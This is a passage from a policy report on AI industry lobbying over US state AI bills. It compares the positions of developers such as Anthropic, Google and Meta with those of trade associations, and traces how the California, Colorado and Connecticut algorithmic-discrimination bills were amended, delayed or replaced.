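Federal preemption could make all these state disputes irrelevant. The Senate Commerce Committee's undated *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* lists Google, Meta, several of their associations and the US Chamber as supporters, probably of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. It also quotes the Technology Councils of North America as saying that a moratorium would provide "breathing room" to develop federal standards. OpenAI favoured preemption as well, while Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

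Anthropic and the associations both want federal rules, but they disagree about whether states should be able to act in the meantime. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI development would continue without agreement in Washington.

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts co-wrote the June 2026 federal draft, which includes a three-year freeze on state rules. Local advocacy groups wrote to her about the draft on 17 June, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Five weeks later, the Massachusetts Senate voted for the kind of rule the draft was meant to prevent.

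### Sorting the cases

An open contradiction means that a company and its association took opposing public positions. Strategic silence means that only the association took a public position. Shared opposition means that both opposed the bill, and "no gap" means that both supported the policy.

| Bill | Developers in their own names | Associations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Google and Meta: opposed. OpenAI: silent, then opposed in August. Anthropic: letter offering support if amended | TechNet: opposed. AI Alliance: statement supporting a veto | Google, Meta and later OpenAI: shared opposition. Anthropic: partial contradiction of TechNet |
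| California SB 53 (2025, enacted) | Anthropic: letter of support, September. OpenAI: critical letter. Google: no registered position | Chamber of Progress: opposed by 16 July. CCIA and TechNet: joint "oppose unless amended" letter, September | Anthropic: open contradiction of TechNet. Google: possible strategic silence |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, enacted after changes) | Anthropic: public criticism from Clark, June. Google, Meta and OpenAI: no reply to TechCrunch, June | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA and CCIA: joint letter, 12 May. AI Alliance: statement, 10 June; advertisements from 23 November | Google and Meta: probable strategic silence. OpenAI: possible strategic silence |
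| Massachusetts evaluations (2026, pending) | Anthropic: in favour. OpenAI and Google: against the Senate version | CCIA and SIIA: letter against annual audits, 1 July. CCIA and SIIA: second letter, 7 July | Google and CCIA: shared opposition, though to different versions. Anthropic: no known membership, so no established gap |
| Federal preemption (2025 moratorium, defeated) | Google, Meta and OpenAI: in favour. Anthropic: against | TechNet, ITI, NetChoice and US Chamber: in favour | Google and Meta: no gap. Anthropic: open contradiction of TechNet |

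Every open contradiction in the table involves Anthropic, as does the later dispute over chip exports that led it to leave ITI. Google and Meta usually agreed with their associations or said nothing. The gaps therefore look more like a disagreement between Anthropic and most of the industry than a general split between developers and their associations. But five prominent fights are too few to show how often such gaps occur.

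Calling a company's silence "strategic" also assumes a motive that no one can observe. A company may have said nothing because it hadn't decided, or because no reporter asked. Microsoft's declared neutrality on SB 1047 was more informative than silence because it showed that the company had considered the bill and chosen not to take sides.

### Four explanations for a gap

An association may oppose a bill through delegated opposition, where a member asks it to oppose the bill so that the member doesn't have to. But the member may instead have argued for the bill inside the association and lost, or been indifferent to it, or the association's staff may have acted without asking the member.

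The best evidence that a company had a trade association oppose a bill on its behalf would be a draft of the association's letter containing the company's edits, or a payment from the company for the campaign on top of its membership dues. Similar wording in the company's private correspondence would also help, though the company and the association might have copied it from a third source. TechNet opposed SB 1047 while OpenAI was publicly silent, and OpenAI later opposed it too. This is equally consistent with OpenAI delegating its opposition to TechNet and with OpenAI taking several months to decide its position. Emails between the two from before August 2024 could settle this.

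If a company argued against an association's position and lost, there should be evidence from before the association took that position, such as an objection in committee minutes or a request to leave the bill out of a letter. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 only after the associations had first objected to it, so its support doesn't show that it had argued with TechNet in private. Anthropic may have raised no objection in July because it had not yet decided to support the bill. By September, TechNet was criticising provisions that Anthropic was praising, so Anthropic is unlikely to have asked for the letter.

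No public evidence shows that Anthropic sought the amendments to SB 53 through TechNet. A cynical reading is that Anthropic still benefited twice, because the associations helped weaken the bill and Anthropic then got credit for supporting what was left. Anthropic did say that it preferred disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. But benefiting from the associations' lobbying doesn't show that Anthropic requested it.

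Indifference is easier to rule out, because companies often have to disclose their own lobbying. Alphabet and Meta were spending money to lobby on bills like the RAISE Act, so they weren't indifferent to it. This doesn't prove that they had asked NetChoice or the AI Alliance to oppose it. They may have preferred to make their own case to legislators without discussing it with reporters. Indifference is more plausible for companies whose products the bill would not cover. Uber, for example, belonged to the AI Alliance but was not among the large model developers that Field named as the bill's targets.

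Staff are most likely to have acted alone when an association quickly repeats an old position. In the joint letter on SB 53, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet called one of their objections consistent with their position on SB 1047. In Massachusetts, CCIA and SIIA sent the House a letter on 7 July almost identical to the one they had sent six days earlier, and the same regional policy manager signed both for CCIA. Members may have approved the argument once and left staff to reuse it, so the speed shows only that they probably didn't debate each letter. For the AI Alliance's universities, the important evidence would be whether they received the RAISE statement or the advertisements in advance, and whether they had any right to object.

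All four explanations can apply to the same letter. Google might have wanted it, Anthropic might have argued against it, most of the start-ups might never have read it, and the staff might have taken the wording from last year's version. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the members wanted as a group, and the evidence has to be specific to each company.

News reports often don't establish whether companies asked their trade groups to take a position. In November 2026, Hochul vetoed a bill requiring AI services to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reported that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta, among others, had lobbied against it. This shows whom the groups represent, but it isn't evidence that either company had asked them to oppose the bill. The evidence about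 Netflix is better because state records show that it lobbied the governor on the bill.

A company's public statements don't always reflect what it wants either. In October 2026, safety advocates objected to a leaked AI bill from Anthropic, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anyone comparing TechNet's positions only with Anthropic's press statements would have missed that draft.

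### What company disclaimers are worth

Meta states on its website that it does not always agree with the groups it supports, and the dispute over age verification showed that this is true. But this general disclaimer would be there whether or not Meta agreed with CCIA about the RAISE Act, so it is not evidence either way.

Some invented numbers show the difference between a general disclaimer and a specific one. Suppose Meta disagrees with an association on 20 percent of bills. Reading the general disclaimer leaves that estimate at 20 percent for any given bill. Now suppose Meta publicly rejects the association's position on 30 percent of the bills where they disagree, and on 1 percent of those where they agree, perhaps to please a legislator. If Meta rejects the position on a particular bill, the probability that it really disagrees is

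(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.88

If Meta says nothing about the RAISE Act, the probability that it disagrees with its associations falls only from 20 to about 15 percent. On these assumptions, silence is weak evidence of agreement, although a specific statement is strong evidence of disagreement. Silence would be stronger evidence if it came from a company that nearly always spoke up when it disagreed. Meta did speak up on age verification, so its silence on the RAISE Act makes agreement a little more likely. But Meta's own costs were at stake there, and it may not contradict its associations when it has less to lose.

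A disclaimer also doesn't settle who is responsible for the lobbying. Meta can disagree with a CCIA letter and still have helped pay for it. Amazon is more candid on this point, since its policy counts advocacy by the organisations it funds as indirect lobbying. If Meta listed the bills on which it disagreed with its associations, it would lose some goodwill inside them and find it harder to stay silent on unpopular positions it supports.

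## How did industry shape state bills on algorithmic discrimination?

In February 2024, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by an automated system. Her office announced that Microsoft and Workday, a maker of human resources software, supported the bill (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2024). By April, the trade associations TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had registered their opposition.

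### What the bills ask of developers and deployers

The bills cover consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment. CDT (2024), a report by the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, sorts them into bills that cover only employment decisions, bills that also cover workplace surveillance, and general bills on fairness in AI. AB 2930 began as a general bill.

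The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes how the bill, as it stood that summer, divided duties between developers and deployers. A developer had to assess its tool for the risk of discrimination before offering it to customers and every year afterward. It also had to give deployers the results and explain the tool's intended uses and known limits. An employer or other deployer had to tell people about the tool, explain its role in the decision and let them correct wrong data. The deployer also had to do its own assessment, unless the developer had already done one and the deployer used the tool unmodified and as intended. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the company had to reduce that risk before selling or using the tool.

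This division is manageable for Workday, which knows that customers will use its software for hiring. It is harder for OpenAI or Anthropic, because an employer can ask a general-purpose model to rank job applicants and the developer may never find out. If the law treats that developer as the maker of a hiring tool, the developer has to test for discrimination in a use it didn't design the model for.

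As introduced, AB 2930 covered only AI that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, for consequential decisions. A general-purpose model would normally have fallen outside the bill, and a vendor that adapted one for hiring would have counted as the developer. The June 2024 version dropped that wording. AB 1018, which Bauer-Kahan introduced the next year, covered any system "designed or used" to make or facilitate a consequential decision, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). An employer could then have brought a general-purpose model under the law by using it for such decisions, although the bill moved the developer's duties to some deployers that modified a system and used it at large scale.

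Associations tried to shift duties away from developers. Speaking for SIIA, Abbate (2025) argued in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate* that only deployers should have to make disclosures to consumers, because developers often don't know how customers use their products. BSA complained that AB 1018 would make the original developer do much of the testing, even though other companies may customise a system several times before anyone uses it. These arguments are good when applied to a general-purpose model but weaker when applied to a purpose-built hiring tool, whose maker knows what it is for and chose how to train it.

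### Workday's confidential bill

The Record's 2024 investigation *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* describes a model bill that Workday had marked confidential but apparently shared widely with legislators and their aides. The Record obtained a copy and found very similar language in bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

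The evidence that Workday influenced the bills' text is strongest in three of these states. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Workday's head of corporate affairs, Chandler Morse, said the company was "pleased to have contributed" to AB 2930.

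Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. That could be true even though the bills have similar wording, because legislators copy from one another. Shavers, for example, had also spoken to a California legislator about the bills.

The matching text doesn't prove that Workday wrote it first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* shows that an earlier California bill from 2023 already used the disputed phrase "controlling factor". Workday might have contributed to that bill or borrowed from it. ACLU (2026) compared the text of 1,804 state and federal AI bills by computer. This method can trace how far model legislation has spread, but finding out who wrote it first would still require dated drafts or correspondence.

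Workday lobbied directly, but a confidential draft can hide a company's role much as a trade association can. Nobody reading the Rhode Island bill would have had reason to connect it to Workday.

Critics objected that the model bill relied on companies to assess their own tools, required no independent audits and gave workers no right to sue. Workday replied that impact assessments were a "tried and tested tool" and that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with AB 2930. It also said it had been helping to lay the groundwork for AI regulation since 2019. Workday had a direct interest in the rules because a job applicant, Derek Mobley, was suing it over alleged race, age and disability discrimination by its hiring software. The company said the case had no merit.

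The Communications Workers of America, a union, later counted "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states. Its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* includes Colorado in that count but also cites Colorado's 2024 law as an example of pro-worker legislation. If both entries refer to the same bill, a bill that starts from industry wording can still become a law that a union likes.

### Maroney's working group

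Maroney also gave companies a way to reach legislators from many states at once. He announced plans for a multistate AI working group in May 2023, and more than 60 legislators began meeting that September. By October 2024 the group had over 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney said legislators had heard "loud and clear" that the technology industry disliked a patchwork of state laws. The group's goal was to agree on common concepts and definitions that each state could adapt.

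A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on 1 March 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets over 90 percent of its funding from the private sector, organised the meetings. It says that it held open sessions with outside experts and closed ones for legislators and staff, and that a committee of legislators and public officials set the agenda (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The funding gave companies a link to the organiser, but it doesn't show that they chose the group's policies.

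Kawasaki, Hughes, Bauer-Kahan, Maroney and other signatories of the open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* promised to publish draft model bills by January 2025 and collect comments. In SIIA's comments, Abbate asked the group to narrow "algorithmic discrimination" to measurable, demonstrable harm, limit the attorney general's power to demand technical documents and drop rules on labelling AI-generated content. This was more open than Workday's confidential draft because anyone could read and answer SIIA's requests.

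The Future of Privacy Forum withdrew in February 2025, after opponents of state AI laws attacked its role. It denied that it was trying to bring European-style regulation to the states. Some of the group's critics thought its bills would regulate too much, the opposite of what critics said about Workday's bill.

### When is a hiring tool a "controlling factor"?

The most disputed clause in Workday's model bill limited the bill to tools developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could say that a person made the final decision, which would be hard to disprove without an independent audit. Workday defended the distinction between AI that controls a decision and AI that informs a person who remains in control and accountable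 for it.

In April 2024, Bauer-Kahan replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor" throughout AB 2930. The bill later defined a substantial factor as an element "capable of altering the outcome" of the decision-making process.

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and scores them from 0 to 100, and markets it for deciding whom to interview. Whether the law covers the software depends on how the employer uses the score:

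| Use of the score | "Controlling factor" | "Substantial factor" |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below 60 without human review | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter has to approve each rejection but almost always agrees | Disputed, because the employer can say the recruiter decides | Covered |
| The score is 20 percent of an applicant's grade, and recruiters supply the rest | Probably not covered | Covered |
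| The employer ignores the score and uses the software only to store applications | Not covered | Not covered |

In the third case, the software can change the result even though recruiters supply four-fifths of the grade. Suppose applicants need a grade of 70 for an interview and recruiters give one applicant 75. If the software gives that applicant 40, the final grade is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40 = 68, and the applicant is rejected. If it gives 60, the final grade is 72, and the applicant gets an interview.

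"Substantial factor" can also cover software that carries little weight in a decision. If the software supplied 1 percent of the grade, it could still change the result for an applicant just below 70. Bauer-Kahan wanted to exclude algorithms too minor to change a decision, but few scores that employers use would be that minor.

Coverage under Workday's clause also depended on how a tool was marketed, so a vendor could sell it as an aid to recruiters and argue that the law didn't cover it, even if an employer let it reject applicants automatically.

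### How AB 2930 lost Workday

AB 2930 was already milder than the 2023 bill, AB 331, which let individuals sue deployers and required companies to send their assessments to the state. AB 2930 left lawsuits to public authorities and required companies to hand over assessments only on request.

This didn't satisfy most of the industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) shows that a coalition of business associations wanted "controlling factor" itself clarified or narrowed, assessments kept out of public records, and the attorney general to be the only enforcer. BSA was milder and supported the bill if amended, so Microsoft, a BSA member, favoured the bill more than its association did. Labour and consumer groups also offered support if amended, but they wanted a broader definition so that employers couldn't avoid the law by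 having someone approve the software's output without reviewing it.

Bauer-Kahan gave each side some of what it wanted. The labour and consumer groups got the wording "substantial factor". Business got an exemption from public records law and a definition of algorithmic discrimination based on "unlawful discrimination" instead of "unjustified" treatment. Google had also asked for the word "unlawful", but was still among the opponents in July.

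Workday and Microsoft were no longer on the July list of supporters. Workday moved from endorsing the bill to "support if amended", according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Workday blamed earlier amendments, and Morse called it "disappointing" that the company couldn't support the bill. The removal of the term "controlling factor" is a likely reason, because Workday defended that distinction, but there were many other amendments.

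By its last version, AB 2930 covered only employment decisions, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* shows. The bill died without a vote on the Senate floor.

### AB 1018 and the campaign against it

BSA welcomed AB 1018 in February 2025, saying it agreed with Bauer-Kahan about impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI (BSA, 2025). By August, it opposed the bill and wanted companies to conduct assessments and run risk management programmes instead of hiring outside auditors (BSA, 2025).

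The California Chamber of Commerce led a broader coalition against the bill. In an April letter (CalChamber, 2025), the coalition asked legislators to narrow "consequential decisions" and other key terms, and to exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer. An August letter published by TechNet (2025) repeated these requests almost word for word. AB 2930 had also exempted small deployers, but only if their tools affected no more than 999 people a year. Under the coalition's version, a staffing agency with 40 employees could have screened 10,000 applicants and remained exempt.

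The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis is unusually good evidence of influence because it describes the opponents' objections and the changes Bauer-Kahan agreed to make in response.

| What the coalition objected to | What Bauer-Kahan agreed to |
|---|---|
| A right to opt out of automated decisions | Removed it |
| Personal notices before a decision | Allowed a general notice |
| Outside audits of deployers | Removed them |
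| Outside audits of developers | Delayed them until 2030 |
| Too many public authorities able to sue | Reduced the number of local prosecutors who could |

The coalition included many industries besides technology, so the changes can't all be credited to AI companies. Hospitals, insurers and the University of California, which would all have had duties as deployers, also opposed the bill. California's courts also had concerns. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the Judicial Council of California opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

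*The United States*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, describes the lobbying over AB 1018 in the last days of the 2025 session. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity estimated that about 100 people were lobbying around the legislature and that half were there only to kill the bill. This is a partisan estimate, because Gordon was campaigning for the bill and TechEquity's advocacy arm co-sponsored it. SOMO identified TechNet and BSA among the groups lobbying alongside the companies' own staff. The California Chamber also ran digital advertisements and YouTube videos urging officials to "Keep California leading the AI race".

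On 12 September 2025, Bauer-Kahan held the bill until 2026. This gave her time to talk to Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the industry's concerns.

In August 2026 the bill returned without requirements for outside audits or impact assessments. Developers mainly had to give deployers instructions and technical information, and several of the deployers' duties applied only when a decision went against someone. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) called these changes "meaningful improvements", but the council still opposed the bill. BSA had said in 2025 that it wanted companies to do impact assessments, so the new version was weaker than BSA's proposal on this point.

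The bill was ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026). The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that the bill missed the end-of-session deadline and is now dead.

California legislators passed a narrower bill, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). "Primarily" is closer to Workday's "controlling factor" than to AB 2930's "substantial factor". Newsom signed limits on AI in firing decisions that autumn, but gave unions only part of what they wanted (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*).

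### Virginia's veto and Connecticut's narrower law

Virginia came closer than California to a general law. In February 2025, its legislature passed HB 2094, which would have put duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The bill's sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, was on the steering committee of Maroney's working group. Governor Youngkin vetoed the bill in March, as NetChoice had urged.

Maroney's 2024 bill failed in Connecticut but became the model for Colorado's law. Another attempt failed in 2025, and Texas scaled back its proposal the same year, according to MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that legislators were moving from broad laws to narrower disclosure rules.

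Connecticut did the same in 2026. Maroney wrote the new bill, SB 5, with Governor Ned Lamont and Attorney General William Tong. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) announced the bill's signing on 2 June. The bill's rules on employment decisions apply to systems that employers deploy from October 2027.

SB 5 covers systems whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, according to Mondaq, so the critics of "controlling factor" got the broader wording they wanted. But the duties are much lighter. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the employment rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and that the law doesn't address algorithmic discrimination at all. Under SB 5, an employer may have to tell applicants about its software without having to check whether it discriminates,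 although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The industry didn't get everything it wanted in Connecticut. SIIA had asked the working group to drop rules on labelling AI-generated content, but SB 5 includes duties on its provenance, according to Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026).

### Should companies help write these bills?

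Companies that make hiring software know how it works and which tests are practical. Most legislators don't, and few have staff who do. Workday's lobbyist Jarrell Cook told Washington legislators that when they ran for office, most of them had not been thinking about AI as often as Workday did. An early draft from a company can also reveal technical problems before a bill becomes law.

Workday supported AB 2930, which as introduced required notices and annual assessments and prohibited deployers from using discriminatory tools. Some critics told The Record that Workday's model did nothing to protect workers, but that is an overstatement for this version of the bill.

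Consistency is a second argument for a shared draft. An employer hiring in ten states could use one set of procedures, and Shavers argued that conflicting laws would be hard for companies to follow. But a shared draft also spreads its mistakes, so if the phrase "controlling factor" leaves out most hiring software, bills in six states that copy it will all have the same gap.

Legislators who narrow a bill or accept wording to satisfy one company may still face opposition from trade associations. TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed AB 2930 even though Workday and Microsoft supported its original text.

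The strongest objection is to letting a regulated company choose in private which products the law will cover. Legislators can still use a company's expertise if they publish its draft, with the company named as the author, before they introduce a bill. Had they done so, Scherer and other critics could have challenged the term "controlling factor" before it reached six legislatures.

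## How was Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law delayed and replaced?

Colorado passed the kind of general law that failed in California and Virginia. Senator Robert Rodriguez's bill, SB 24-205, got through both chambers in under a month. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for strong state AI laws. Companies originally had until 1 February 2026 to comply. Legislators postponed the law in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, seven weeks before the new start date, so companies never had to comply with it.

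The 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A developer that took certain steps, such as giving its customers documentation, gained a "rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care, as Plural Policy's *SB 24-205* (2024) explains. The attorney general would then have had to prove otherwise. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes and assess their systems every year.

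### Who wanted the 2024 bill changed

FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists lobbyists' positions on the bill. CCIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Denver Metro Chamber opposed it. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce had lobbyists working to amend it, as did the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Hospital Association. Amazon and Meta each had one lobbyist working to amend the bill and several only monitoring it.

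CCIA therefore took a harder position than Google, Meta and Amazon, all of which it counted as supporters in 2025. The position gap is mild at most, because "amending" can mean anything from fixing a definition to removing the bill's main provisions. CCIA's entry also starts a week after Polis signed the bill, and the US Chamber's starts the day before the House passed it, so the two groups had little or no time to fight it in the legislature.

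Chamber of Progress (2024) testified against the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at AI would ignore discrimination that happens offline and that Colorado should strengthen its existing civil rights law instead. It also described the industry's voluntary efforts, including Google's. BSA, whose members included Microsoft and Workday, recommended specific changes to the text.

Rodriguez chaired a task force on the law after the 2024 session. In a letter to the task force, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), Chamber of Progress called the law "deeply flawed" and again objected to the law's definitions. The letter is dated December 2025 but was probably written a year earlier.

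In spring 2025 Rodriguez proposed a narrower law, SB 25-318, which would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as AI use that violates existing anti-discrimination law. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber still opposed it, while TechNet and ITI asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). On 5 May, the committee killed the bill 5–2 at Rodriguez's request.

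### How the special session ended in a delay

Polis called a special session that August, mainly to close part of a $783 million budget gap, and put AI on the agenda. Rodriguez did not want it there but introduced SB 4, which would have replaced the 2024 law with lighter disclosure duties. A rival House bill would have delayed the rules until October 2026.

The Senate's business committee heard 45 witnesses on SB 4 on 21 August. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 in support, most of whom represented consumer, disability or labour groups or spoke for themselves. The 14 who wanted amendments included TechNet, CCIA, the Colorado Chamber, two state offices and the Colorado Association of School Executives. NetChoice was one of three opponents. The committee passed the bill 4 to 3.

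Some of the business witnesses had previously testified for other organisations. Michelle Bourgeois spoke for the Colorado Technology Association in May and for the school executives in August. Jon Nordmark also spoke for the technology association in May, then for the company Iterate AI. Both may have had good reason to speak for each organisation, but a legislator who counted organisations across the two hearings would have overestimated how many people were objecting.

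The most detailed account of what followed is The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. The Colorado Chamber, which had a side in the dispute, publishes that news site, but the article also quotes the bill's supporters at length.

The sponsors told colleagues that they had a deal combining new consumer protections with cuts to the 2024 law's requirements. Late on Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez introduced an amendment that made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable and removed a safe harbour from the bill. Technology leaders warned that AI development would leave the state, and public bodies also objected. By Monday the sponsors saw no way to pass the bill in the Senate, so Rodriguez replaced its contents with a provision delaying the 2024 law to 30 June 2026.

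The Senate passed the delay by 32 votes to 2. The House followed on 26 August and Polis signed it two days later (Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025)). Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the 2024 law and SB 4, took her name off the bill. She said technology companies had told the sponsors that "Liability for us is the non-starter."

Loren Furman, who runs the Colorado Chamber, said the amendment would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system. But Colorado was also the only state with a general AI discrimination law, so almost any liability clause in it would have been unique, which weakens the objection.

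The article identifies no AI developer that rejected the deal. The organisations it names as welcoming the delay are the state chamber, the Boulder Chamber and groups representing school boards and school executives. The schools said they could not afford to comply by February.

### What joint and several liability would have meant

Suppose a court awards $100,000 to a job applicant whom an employer's software unlawfully rejected, and finds the software's developer 20 percent at fault and the employer 80 percent. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full amount from either, and whichever pays can then try to recover the other's share.

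| Situation | Developer pays in the end | Employer pays in the end | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, both can pay | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, both can pay | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Several liability, employer has only $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several, employer has only $10,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

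The choice of rule matters most when one defendant can't pay. Several liability leaves the applicant $70,000 short, while joint and several liability makes the developer pay four and a half times its share. Under the second rule, a developer with thousands of small customers would in effect guarantee the damages owed by all of them.

Conversely, the rule could require a school district that bought software from a start-up to pay the start-up's share if the start-up went bankrupt. This may help explain why public bodies objected.

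Supporters of the rule can reply that a rejected applicant rarely knows whether the software or the employer caused the discrimination. The developer and the employer have the evidence and can dispute their shares of the damages with each other. But the developer may have been unable to stop a customer from misusing its product, and the amendment would have exposed it to that customer's share.

### xAI's lawsuit and the replacement

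Polis then convened a working group of technology groups and consumer advocates. Supporters of its work later said the negotiations took six months and hundreds of hours, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189* (2026).

xAI sued the state in April 2026, before the legislature acted on the result. It argued that the 2024 law violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Enforcement stopped after the suit, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). This had little effect at first, because the law was not yet in force. Mills still described enforcement as suspended in October, but it isn't clear how far the suspension applies to the 2026 law, which lacks many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

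Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* described the new rules as "designed to appease the tech industry" and reported that the bill's sponsors said repealing the old law would make xAI's lawsuit moot. The House passed the bill 57 to 6 on 9 May (PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026)), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

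No witness opposed SB26-189 at the Senate hearing on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) shows the Colorado Technology Association, the hospital association and the school executives supporting it alongside the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado. The Colorado Chamber still wanted amendments, as did Consumer Reports, which had supported SB 4 the previous August. TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice did not testify.

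### How the two laws differ

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | AI is a "substantial factor" that could alter a consequential decision | AI output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments | Every year, plus a risk management programme | None; companies keep records for three years |
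| Notices | Notice before a decision, and reasons after an adverse one | General notice before, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Appeals | Human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Liability | Attorney general enforces; no new right to sue | The same, but courts divide fault in discrimination suits under other state laws |
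| Rulemaking | Optional | Attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and appeals by 1 January 2027 |

The liability provisions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* are nearly the opposite of those in the August 2025 amendment. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers, and the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. In the example above, the developer would normally owe $20,000 even if the employer were bankrupt. It would owe nothing under these provisions if the employer had used the software in a way that the developer neither intended nor marketed.

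Developers did lose some protection, because the law voids contract terms that make a customer cover the developer's share of liability for discrimination, or make the developer cover the customer's. A software company can no longer use its standard contract to pass its $20,000 to the employer.

The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before suing. That requirement ends in 2030 and does not apply to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

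Even so, the 2026 law covers more systems than California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. DLA Piper (2026) notes that California's rules apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A score that a recruiter weighs against other evidence could fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules.

### Which requests the new law met

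The Chamber of Progress had asked Colorado to rely on civil rights law, and the 2026 law drops the separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Business groups had opposed joint and several liability, and the new law divides fault instead. Both changes match positions the associations took, but that does not show whether their lobbying caused them.

Organisations that use AI also gained special arrangements in health care, insurance, credit and education, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). Most of the law does not apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders can use notices they already send under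 federal law, and schools can use their existing procedures for student records.

The hospital association sought amendments in 2024 and the school executives sought them in 2025, and both supported the 2026 bill. This suggests that the sponsors built their majority partly by dealing with deployers one sector at a time, and that "Big Tech" was not solely responsible for the bill's passage.

### What AI developers said in their own names

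xAI took the clearest public position of any frontier developer, by going to court. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon registered lobbyists on the 2024 bill, but the entries don't show which amendments they wanted. For the special session, FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), an early list, has Microsoft amending SB 4 and Amazon monitoring it. Google is absent. Microsoft's lobbying firm, Politicalworks, was also working on the bill for Comcast, eBay and a payments industry coalition.

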